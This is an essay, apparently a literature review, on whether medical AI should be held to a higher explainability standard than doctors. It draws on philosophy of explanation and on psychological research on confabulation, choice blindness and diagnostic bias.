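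Even if AI's errors are unfamiliar, AI may not have to explain itself, because testing may be a better way to find those errors. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital give the same cases to its doctors and to a model separately, and count how often both are wrong. In their example, doctors miss 9.5% of cases and the model misses 7.5%, so if their errors were unrelated, both would miss about 0.7%. If both miss 1.5%, the hospital can tell without any explanations that the model fails disproportionately on cases doctors already miss. However, such tests are weak on rare events. The hospital would need about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples of a serious harm that occurs in 1% of cases, and a one-in-a-million disaster would almost certainly not turn up. Hill's argument is strongest for those disasters, provided AI's explanations would reveal the danger rather than disguise it.

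### Faults and unreadable reasons

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue openly for "a double standard", by which they mean a difference in what we demand, whether or not it is unfair. They name two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms:

- An algorithm malfunctions because of a technical detail. People then need an explanation of its design, and an account of what it "believed" and "wanted" is not enough.
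- An algorithm is a "proper black box", meaning that nobody has access to its "reasons" even when it works correctly. No genuine explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is available, so people have to rely on its design.

Their example of a malfunction is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. Software controlled the aircraft's stability and relied heavily on one sensor. The sensor failed and sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. An engineer who wants to prevent another crash has to know that one faulty sensor could cause this. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it leaves that out.

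Something similar could happen in diagnosis. Suppose a hospital's AI system uses the D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of clots, and treats results below 0.5 micrograms per millilitre as normal. The laboratory then switches to nanograms per millilitre, so a normal result of 0.3 arrives as 300. The system treats this as 600 times the limit and flags a possible embolism in one healthy patient after another. If it cites a very high D-dimer, its explanation is faithful and may help a doctor notice that something is wrong. Stopping the false alarms still requires someone who knows how the software reads laboratory results.

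Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms against the objection that people malfunction too. Some people with neurological disorders swear at others involuntarily, and we explain this by the disorder rather than by a wish to insult. If we want design explanations for faulty people as well as faulty machines, the standard looks the same for both. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that we can often give such explanations for algorithms but seldom for brains, because we know much more about how algorithms work. We can also redesign an algorithm, which makes us more responsible for what it does. They rely on a principle they share with Zerilli and colleagues, that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible without an unreasonable burden. In a footnote they suggest that people, unlike machines, also have a right to privacy. They treat the higher standard as a default, which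 we might give up if it would keep a powerful system out of use where it could do great good.

A defender of parity can accept all this about malfunctions and still want the same standard for everyday explanations. After a serious mistake, a hospital may ask how long the doctor had been awake and whether two drugs came in similar boxes. This is about the closest anyone can get to a design explanation of a person, and the hospital doesn't ask for it with every diagnosis. Investigators may need to examine an AI system's software after a failure, but that is no reason for the doctor at the bedside to demand a technical account with each suggestion. Malfunctions are a good reason to require hospitals and manufacturers to keep records and let investigators see them.

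The argument about proper black boxes does apply to everyday explanations. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures, using 1,200 numbers that each give the colour of one pixel. The deciding factor might be a combination such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅. Nobody can translate that into a belief, such as that dogs have four legs. We might truthfully say that the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but in the next picture the second pixel may make no difference. Dennett held that we can credit a thing with beliefs only if doing so helps us predict what it will do, and here it doesn't. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that an approximate explanation doesn't help either, because we can't compare it with a factor we don't understand.

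Their conclusion about approximations is too strong, since a researcher can test an approximation by changing the picture, even without understanding the formula. Doctors may also be black boxes of this kind. The doctor who recognised an embolism might be unable to name the features of the man's face and posture that reminded her of last week's patient. If so, AI is not unique in having reasons that nobody can put into words. The remaining difference is that engineers can examine an AI system but can't examine her. It isn't obvious how much they would learn, though, because someone could know every layer of a network and still not know why it flagged a possible embolism in this man.

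Language models readily produce fluent reasons that sound like beliefs. By Dennett's test, those reasons count as beliefs only if they help us predict the model's answers about other patients.

### Who answers for a mistake

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, start closer to the view that we shouldn't ask more of AI than of doctors. They reject absolute explainability, the view that AI must be explainable no matter what, in favor of relative explainability, on which we decide how much explanation to require of AI by comparing it with the other ways we make the same decisions. *Data over dialogue* (2025) likewise treats the comparison with opaque human reasoning as a powerful objection to giving up opaque AI entirely.

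In medicine, AI is being compared with doctors who are short of time. Doctors seldom deduce a diagnosis from established rules about which diseases cause which symptoms, though that might be the ideal. Instead they use heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore some of the information to reach a decision quickly. The medical profession accepts these because they are practical and reliable enough. According to Kempt and colleagues, a doctor who explains such a diagnosis is explaining why she looked for certain evidence, and so explains her procedure rather than the diagnosis itself. It would be a double standard to hold AI to an ideal that we excuse doctors from meeting.

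Kempt and colleagues nevertheless think that AI should meet a higher standard, because of responsibility. Their argument goes like this:

1. A doctor who uses a heuristic has chosen to use it. She can decide that it has let her down and order more tests.
2. Because she had that choice, and could explain it if asked, she can take responsibility for the result.
3. An AI tool is like a heuristic that she can't opt out of, since it usually produces the data on which she bases her diagnosis.
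4. We can't hold the machine responsible for its mistakes, so the responsibility falls on her.
5. She can reasonably accept it only if she is able to understand how the machine works and how its errors occur, for example that it gives too much weight to a patient's sex.

On this view, holding AI to a higher standard is not a double standard, because doctors, unlike AI, have to answer for their mistakes. Whether a court would hold a doctor liable is a separate question.

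The argument is weakest in its claims about choice. The doctor in the embolism case was reminded of last week's patient involuntarily and could choose only whether to check. A doctor who reads an AI system's suggestion often has the same choice. Kempt and colleagues are right about a system that turns raw scanner data into the only image the doctor sees, but a language model that offers a second opinion is easier to ignore. Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, which would give them something to fall back on. If doctors can really set the AI aside, this argument for a higher standard is much weaker.

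Kempt and colleagues don't require doctors to understand the machine, which they consider almost impossible. They note that one specialist may operate an MRI scanner while another interprets the pictures. They would move most of the explaining to certification, where regulators would test AI systems for accuracy and reliability much as they test drugs. Regulators could also require heat maps or information about the training data, and Kempt and colleagues would not certify a system that was no better than people. Doctors and patients would get "interpretability", which here means enough meaningful information to weigh the risks and benefits, like the leaflet that comes with a drug. Kempt and colleagues want both certification and interpretability, because a doctor using an uncertified system "may read anything into a machine's behavior", and the results of a system that isn't interpretable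 might be accurate but of little use to her or her patient.

This puts them close to Da Silva, who also relied on institutions to test AI before it reaches patients. The higher standard is mainly one for performance, so an AI system could meet it while giving the doctor little explanation of why it flagged a possible embolism in a particular man. A certified system also has to work well where doctors use it. Kempt and colleagues themselves mention eye-scanning software that did well in the laboratory but then had trouble with things as minor as indoor lighting. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* adds that people often find it hard to work with a system that gives no explanations, so an accurate system can make their final decisions worse.

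Giving doctors more explanation has its own risk. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that when a language model writes out its reasoning, doctors may take the text for its real reasons and wrongly believe they understand the tool. A drug leaflet is unlikely to mislead them in this way, because it doesn't read like reasoning about a particular patient. A doctor who was misled would feel able to take responsibility without knowing what Kempt and colleagues say she needs to know.

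### Reasons that bind

Suppose the doctor believes her note about the pulse and the calf, but it is false. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that her explanation may become more accurate with time. Someone who states a reason describes her own mind and also commits herself to acting on that reason. Colleagues who read the note will expect her to go by pulse and calf with the next patient, and may criticise her if she doesn't, so she begins to check them before deciding. Philosophers call this "mindshaping". Mindshaping can't change what led her to the first diagnosis, as Peters acknowledges, but it can make her explanation a better guide to her later ones.

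Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one model makes the decision and another, such as LIME, explains it. He imagines a model that predicts which prisoners will reoffend. It uses their ethnicity, but the explanation gives their age as the reason, because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation has no effect on the model and stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. A person who had given age as the reason would tend to start using it. Peters claims only that people sometimes explain themselves better than AI does, which is enough to refute the view that the two are always equally opaque.

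Peters also defends doctors' intuitions. A doctor may have once reasoned out a snap judgment step by step during her training, then repeated it until it became automatic. She may have forgotten her reasons, but her teachers had examined them. This would make some opaque judgments more trustworthy than they look, although he admits that doctors can absorb prejudices from their training in the same way.

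Some experiments support the idea that giving reasons can affect what people choose afterwards. Researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons. When they later chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a study of political opinions, changes produced by a similar trick were still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons. But these people had become attached to choices they never made. A doctor who has argued for a mistaken diagnosis of embolism might likewise become more attached to it, which would make her more predictable without helping her patient.

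Peters also points out that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, and infers that people mostly act in line with those reasons. The rarity of such accusations is weak evidence in medicine, because colleagues could catch a doctor being inconsistent only by comparing her notes on many patients with what she did for each, and they have little occasion to do that.

A trial of antibiotic prescribing among 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles provides some evidence about doctors. Some of them had to justify themselves in writing when they prescribed antibiotics for coughs and colds that don't call for them. According to *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, which reports a pilot trial of the method, the clinician's justification went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If she gave none, the record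 showed that. She didn't have to write anything if she cancelled the prescription.

Inappropriate prescribing fell significantly more among clinicians who got the justification prompts than among those who did not. In the year after the researchers turned the prompts off, the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had received them and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% among the controls, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who had instead received emails comparing them with the best performers were still doing significantly better than the controls.

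The trial suggests that having to give reasons changes what doctors do, but mostly while someone is asking for them. This fits Peters's emphasis on social pressure and counts against the idea that doctors keep regulating themselves once the pressure is gone. The trial doesn't test his central claim, because a clinician could avoid answering the prompt by cancelling the prescription, and nobody checked whether those who wrote a justification followed it with later patients. A diagnostic note puts the doctor under less pressure than the prompt did, unless she expects someone to hold her to what she wrote.

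Language models don't quite fit the contrast that Peters draws. The same model writes both the diagnosis and the reasons, and everything it writes in a conversation becomes input for what it writes next. If it states early on that it goes by pulse and calf, this can influence its later answers, whereas a LIME explanation can't influence the model it describes. But the influence normally ends with the conversation. A model given the next patient in a new conversation has no record of the reasons it gave for the last, and the inconsistent answers that Amoei and colleagues mention suggest that it may be inconsistent even about the same patient. Developers could extend the influence beyond one conversation by storing a model's stated reasons or training it to follow them. Until they do, Peters is right to warn that reasons in a human style may lead people to place a kind of trust in AI that it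 hasn't earned, since they are used to reason-givers who can be held to what they say.

### The facts that would decide it

The arguments of Hill, Günther and Kasirzadeh, and Kempt and colleagues could all hold even if doctors' explanations were never faithful, because they rest on other differences between doctors and AI. Hill's argument depends on whether doctors can foresee each other's mistakes better than they can foresee an AI system's. The dermatologists' poor predictions address only one side of that comparison. In a fair test, doctors would predict the errors of a colleague and of a model on the same cases, after working with each for a similar time.

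Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument depends on how much engineers can learn about a faulty or puzzling diagnosis by examining the system that made it, and on whether making systems easier to examine would make their diagnoses less accurate. The argument about responsibility depends on how often doctors can and do set aside an AI system's output, which hospitals could observe for themselves. Kempt and colleagues' solution also requires a system to be as accurate in the clinics that buy it as it was when it was certified.

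Peters needs evidence about the same doctor over time. If a doctor writes that she judges breathless patients by their pulse and calves, her decisions about the next fifty should depend on those signs more than her earlier decisions did. This change should also be larger than any change in a model that has given the same reasons.

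## Whether people know why they judged as they did

The parity argument starts from the claim that people often can't tell what led them to a decision, and its critics mostly don't dispute this. The evidence comes from psychological studies of shoppers, students and volunteers rather than doctors. These experiments show that people can be badly wrong about their own reasons, though more recent ones show that people can also be right, and more accurate than a well-informed stranger.

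### Shoppers and stockings

Bortolotti's example of three people choosing stockings is based on a real study. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two surveys in which passing shoppers picked the best-quality garment from a row. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the garment furthest to the right, and chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

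Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly. The study also can't show which shoppers chose by position, because the effect appears only in the totals. Position may have worked by making the last pair of stockings look better. If so, a shopper who said she chose that pair because it looked sheerer was telling the truth but leaving out why it looked that way.

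People also make the opposite mistake of citing influences that had no effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Afterwards 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise. These studies don't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

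### Why strangers' guesses matter

Mistakes alone would not show that people lack inner access to their reasons, since they might look inward and misread what they find. Nisbett and Wilson went further, arguing that someone who explains a judgment works out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than consulting a memory of making it. To support this, they compared people's explanations with outsiders' predictions. They didn't do this for the stockings, and the clearest comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows.

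In that experiment, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers measured a detail's true effect by comparing the ratings of readers who had seen it with those of readers who had not. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

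The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| What readers rated | Readers' explanations compared with observers' predictions | Readers' explanations compared with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
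| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but this doesn't show that they did so by introspection. The observers' predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, even though the observers had made no judgment to look back on. They knew that people take a good academic record as a sign of intelligence, and the readers could have used the same common knowledge. For the other three ratings, common knowledge was a poor guide, and the readers did as badly as the observers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

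The embolism note would fail this test even if it were faithful. A medical student who had never met the patient could guess that a doctor who suspected a clot had relied on the fast pulse and swollen calf, since both are on the Wells checklist. To show that she knew why she suspected a clot, the doctor would have to report something the student couldn't guess, such as the resemblance to last week's patient.

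*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticizes this comparison, arguing that similarity between observers and subjects is confounded as evidence, and that Nisbett and Wilson's data may reflect what subjects thought the researchers wanted. Readers and observers would agree about intelligence if both were guessing, but also if the readers had looked inward and the common theory happened to be true. This objection is weaker for liking, where the two groups agreed and were both wrong. The comparison is also limited because its figures are averages over many readers, and each correlation rests on only five details. If one reader disliked the applicant for spilling the coffee, and knew it, while another found it endearing, the average would hide both reactions. A better test would estimate separately what influenced each person.

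### Reasons for choices nobody made

Some striking false explanations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In a test from the 1970s, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a chicken's claw to the half of one patient's brain that controlled speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half that controlled speech had no information about the snow, so he gave a reason for the shovel that fitted the claw. This shows that people can give a fluent and sincere explanation without access to the cause of their choice, but not that people with intact brains usually do.

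Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced the card trick used in the face experiments that Peters relies on. Each of 120 participants chose between two women's faces 15 times. In three rounds, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 rounds, or 13%. Including switches they said afterwards they had noticed, the figure is at most 26%. They noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness". Some explanations could not have been true, because they praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others fitted only the original choice, as when a participant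 praised a woman's smile although the woman shown after the switch wasn't smiling, so participants sometimes still gave their real reason. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Johansson and colleagues also mention a "radical reading", in which people's explanations of their ordinary choices are suspect too. The experiment doesn't establish that, because someone who can normally report her reasons might still make some up when she is holding what looks like proof that she chose differently.

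Some participants may also have noticed more than they admitted. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the trick on a computer with 64 people, who protested at slightly more than half of the switches. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified about 65% of the switches they had let pass. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened more at switched pictures than at others, even when they said nothing. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the switch was part of the experiment. In the first of the two experiments, ten people never protested, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

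The 65% figure mostly reflects the first experiment, which used colour photographs of various subjects. In that experiment people later identified 83% of the switches they had let pass. The second experiment used faces, as Johansson and colleagues had done, and the figure was only 29%. Many people in the original study may really have missed the switch. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, where nobody can blame the computer, though a participant may be reluctant to accuse the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

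People may also remember their real judgment after defending a false one. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic various faces looked, and later changed some ratings by three points out of ten. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But once they knew the researchers had altered some ratings, they gave the altered figure as their own in only 3% of trials. Likewise, if a colleague entered a diagnosis under a doctor's name by mistake and she defended it, she might still remember her own once someone told her the record might be wrong.

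No published study appears to have switched clinicians' own diagnoses for different ones and asked them to explain the substituted ones. Eyewitness research is closer to diagnosis than attractiveness research is, because an identification can be correct or incorrect. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* describes an experiment in which people watched films of mock crimes, picked the culprit from a line-up, and in some trials had to explain a choice they had not made. The paper reports that more than 70% of people in choice blindness experiments typically miss the switch. Doctors might do better, since Grassi and colleagues cite several studies in which people caught more switches when the choice mattered to them.

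### What a person can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained themselves no better than observers did, but attribute this to the questions they were asked. On their theory, a person solving a problem holds in short-term memory the small amount of information she is attending to. If she thinks aloud, she can put this into words with little extra effort. If a researcher asks for her motives or reasons, she may have to infer them because they were never in her short-term memory. If he asks afterwards, she may also have forgotten some of what was there. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes this worse by inviting her to piece together a theory about herself.

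Ericsson and Simon therefore trust reports made during a task more than later answers to "why" questions. They also suggest a way to tell whether someone is remembering or guessing. Suppose a researcher asks someone whether she solved a puzzle by breaking it into smaller goals. If she says only "yes", she may be guessing. If she immediately names particular goals, and these fit the other evidence of how she solved it, she is probably remembering. Likewise, a doctor who says that she considered pneumonia until she saw that the patient had no fever has given better evidence of her thinking than one who says only that she weighed the alternatives.

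But a report of what someone attended to may leave out what caused their judgment. The doctor who recognised an embolism within seconds could have thought aloud honestly and said little more than "embolism". Ericsson and Simon observe that mental processes tend to become automatic with repetition, which leaves fewer steps to report. Experienced doctors should therefore have the least to say about the diagnoses they make most often.

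*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a mental process, rather than just the process itself. It says they also confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or remembering afterwards. A shopper might be fully aware of comparing the stockings and settling on the last pair, yet have no idea that its position influenced her. On this view, her ignorance would not be evidence that introspection had failed.

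This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with doctors' explanations. Someone who asks why a doctor suspected an embolism wants to know what caused the suspicion. If introspection can't reveal causes, a doctor could introspect faultlessly and still give an unfaithful explanation.

### A hundred choices between homes

The best evidence that people do know what their choices depend on comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In three of its five studies, 723 people made choices and then explained them. In the other two, 421 observers tried to work out how some of those people had chosen.

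Each person in the first group made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described both options on the same nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to report it. Afterwards people rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

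To check these ratings, Morris and colleagues estimated from the choices themselves how much weight each person had given to each attribute. In the standard model, a home's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of that attribute:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.415 to her, and one that scores 0.3 and 1.0 is worth 0.425, so she should narrowly prefer the second. Someone who cares only about size should choose the first. A person's weights are hard to infer from one choice but much easier to infer from a hundred. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute or treating every attribute that matters as equally important. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the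 full calculation, but only 40% of the participants did.

The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding everyone who relied on one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% by chance.

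These observers had a better chance of doing well than Nisbett and Wilson's, because each saw all the choices of one person from the first group and was paid for accuracy. Yet the people who had made the choices did better, with average correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This result meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-awareness. The result would have surprised many specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

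People might have beaten the observers by knowing their own tastes rather than by remembering how they chose. Someone who has always hated small homes could report a high weight for size without introspecting. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They don't claim to have ruled it out. Whether a correct report came from memory or from general self-knowledge makes little difference when judging its faithfulness.

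The larger limitation is that the model contained only the nine attributes in the table. The researchers shuffled the order of the options, so if a home's place on the screen had swayed people, as position swayed the shoppers, the effect would have looked like random variation. Morris and colleagues showed that people know how much they cared about each item on a list, but they didn't test whether people notice influences that aren't on it.

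### When doctors should know their own reasons

People in both lines of research answered soon after choosing, so delay can't explain why they explained their choices of homes so much more accurately than their choices of stockings. Nisbett and Wilson often asked within seconds, and people were still wrong. It's more likely that people did better with homes because Morris and colleagues asked about influences that people had in front of them and would expect to matter.

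A doctor's explanation should be more accurate when she reads the findings one at a time, as in a chart or a list of laboratory results, because she attends to each one. If she waits for a D-dimer result before deciding, she will probably know whether it changed her mind. She should be much less reliable about what she takes in without attending to it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook posture, gaze and tone of voice, partly because we have few words for them. The embolism patient's hunched posture is one such cue. They also expected people to overlook things that didn't happen. A doctor might rule out pneumonia because the patient never coughed, but later say she did so because of his swollen calf.

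A doctor may leave even a cue she noticed out of her explanation if it doesn't seem like a reason. Nisbett and Wilson thought that trained people would report accurately where their profession teaches which signs should lead to which conclusions, though they attributed this accuracy to remembering the rules. We would then expect doctors to be fairly accurate about textbook signs that really drive the diagnosis, but seldom to mention the order in which they heard the symptoms or the patient they saw just before. We would also expect them to cite textbook signs that made no difference, as the students did when they blamed the power saw. The doctor in the embolism case both omits something that influenced her and cites a sign that didn't.

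In the study of homes and films, people's accuracy about what they had relied on ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found that reasoning ability, experience and people's ratings of their own insight did not reliably predict this accuracy. If doctors vary as much, a hospital can't assume that those who feel sure of their reasons are the ones who know them. Morris and colleagues also measured what people relied on across a hundred choices, whereas a doctor's note explains one diagnosis. A doctor could know that she generally gives a lot of weight to the pulse and still be wrong about whether it mattered for a particular patient.

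Delay should make people's explanations even less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations become more stereotyped with time, because people forget details of the situation and fill the gaps with what is typical. A doctor who speaks as she examines a patient may mention that he looks like the man she saw last week. If she writes her note an hour later, she is more likely to give the reasons any doctor would give for suspecting an embolism.

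## How an early diagnosis shapes the findings cited for it

A doctor who has forgotten why she suspected an embolism may fill the gap with textbook reasons. But her explanation can also go wrong when she remembers perfectly well what she saw. Suppose the breathless man's left calf is only slightly thicker than his right, and he winces a little when she presses it. With pneumonia in mind, she might have thought nothing of it, or never looked at his legs. Instead, the following happens:

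1. He reminds her of last week's patient, so she thinks of embolism.
2. Because she is thinking of embolism, she examines his legs, where such clots often start.
3. She has to decide whether a doubtful calf counts as swollen and tender. Since she already suspects a clot, she decides that it does.
4. She writes in her note that she suspects an embolism because of a swollen, tender calf.

Her note is unfaithful because it gives the calf finding as the reason for her suspicion, when the finding was partly a result of that suspicion. She invented nothing, and the calf did make her surer, but the note makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Of the patient's 7.5 points on the Wells score, 3 came directly from her opinion that embolism was the most likely diagnosis. If the 3 points for the calf also depended on that opinion, the opinion accounted for 80% of the score, and only the 1.5 points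 for his heart rate were independent of it.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, mostly with pictures, because researchers can then control exactly what doctors see.

### Recognition without reasons

Much of the research on the first step comes from Geoffrey Norman, Lee Brooks and their colleagues at McMaster University in Canada. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) showed residents and general practitioners some cases of skin disorders, then asked them to diagnose others. The doctors did better on a case that resembled an earlier one than on a case of the same disease that looked different. The correct diagnosis was always among the options, so the earlier case must have done more than bring the name of the disease to mind. The effect was still there two weeks later. It also didn't depend on whether the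 doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for alternative diagnoses before choosing, which suggests that careful thought doesn't remove it.

Estimates of how much similarity to an earlier example affects diagnosis vary with the measure. Norman and Brooks attribute about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology to similarity to a particular earlier example. *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992) describes the same line of research as showing a 10% to 15% difference in accuracy. On either figure, much of diagnosis could still rest on ordinary reasoning from signs.

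Norman, Young and Brooks (2007) reviewed this work in *Non‐analytical models of clinical reasoning* and concluded that doctors retrieve earlier cases rapidly and probably can't observe themselves doing it. This may be why dermatologists were so poor at predicting their colleagues' errors. A dermatologist knows which textbook signs a colleague would cite, but not which former patient the colleague will be reminded of.

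Radiologists can suspect cancer before they have found any sign of it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested 49 breast radiologists in four experiments. In the first, 14 of them saw each pair of mammograms for half a second. They clicked on an outline of the breasts to show where an abnormality was most likely to be, then rated how abnormal the case looked. Half of the cases had cancer, and the researchers had excluded obvious cancers. Choosing the higher-rated of one cancer case and one healthy case would have identified the cancer roughly three times in four. But only 21% of the clicks on cancer cases landed in the right area, compared with 18% expected from random clicks.

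In another experiment, the radiologists saw one breast at a time. They did better than chance even when the image showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, so they can't have been responding to the tumour itself. Evans and colleagues think they had learned to recognise something in the fine texture of the tissue, but stress that this first impression is far too unreliable for a diagnosis. In practice, a radiologist then searches the image, and if she finds a suspicious mass, she describes it in her report. Her description may be accurate, but it would leave out what first made her suspicious, which she may have no words for.

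### Seeing what the diagnosis predicts

In a 1992 study, Norman and colleagues tested whether an expected diagnosis changes what experts see. Four leading children's radiologists and four first-year radiology residents read 50 chest X-rays. About half came from small children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, and the rest from children without lung disease. Each film came with a one-line history. For the 26 films that were hard to read, the researchers varied the history, listing fever, cough and rapid breathing half the time and otherwise describing a well child having a check before an operation. The readers marked each of five signs of bronchiolitis as present, absent or equivocal, and rated how likely the disease was.

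The table gives the average number of signs they reported on the ambiguous films, counting equivocal ones.

| Readers | Film came from | History of illness | History of a well child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A child with bronchiolitis | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Experts | A child without it | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Residents | A child with bronchiolitis | 2.29 | 1.79 |
| Residents | A child without it | 1.54 | 0.89 |

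On ambiguous films of healthy lungs, the experts reported twice as many signs of disease when the history suggested disease. On films from children with bronchiolitis, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Norman and Brooks later summarised the result as an increase of about 50% on normal and abnormal films alike, but the figure in the original paper was 25% to 50%, and most of the increase came from the healthy children. The sample was very small. When the researchers counted only the signs marked as definitely present, the effect was not significant among the experts but remained significant among the residents.

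In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, three experts read the 50 films twice, a week apart, with no suggestions, no history and no request for a diagnosis. They often changed their minds, and the researchers used these changes to check whether the experts were judging each sign separately. In 16 of the 150 pairs of readings, an expert reversed the verdict on all five signs. In 14 of those 16, all five changes went the same way, either from diseased to healthy or from healthy to diseased. If the experts had judged the signs independently, this would have happened about once. They had apparently formed an opinion about the child and settled the doubtful signs to agree with it.

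A doctor may also overlook a visible sign until she has a diagnosis to connect it with. *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* reports an experiment in which medical students and experts looked at head-and-shoulders photographs of patients, mostly from textbooks. Each photograph showed a key sign of the patient's illness. Both groups became about 20% more accurate when someone described the sign to them, and both reported more of the signs when they knew the correct diagnosis.

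Leblanc, Brooks and Norman (2002), in *Believing is seeing*, also studied how a diagnostic hypothesis affects the interpretation of clinical features. Leblanc's thesis, *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, describes a series of such experiments in which participants looked at photographs of patients or at electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, after the researcher had suggested either the correct diagnosis or a different one. The suggestion affected which signs they reported and how they interpreted the ambiguous ones. Proposing a competing diagnosis afterwards had a large effect on their conclusions but little on the signs they reported. A doctor might therefore stop suspecting an embolism and still tell the next doctor that the calf is swollen.

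An early diagnosis may sway people even when the evidence is unambiguous. Hannah and Brooks (2006), in *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, gave people clear pictures, explicit rules for classifying them and as much time as they liked. People still leaned towards whichever category the researchers had asked them to consider first. The study used laboratory categories rather than diseases.

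Doctors can still have good reason to consider the likely diagnosis when they look for signs. Norman and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a heart can look enlarged on an X-ray merely because the patient was turned to one side, and that part of a radiologist's skill is knowing which oddities matter in which patient. They saw nothing wrong with letting an accurate patient history influence how a radiologist reads an X-ray.

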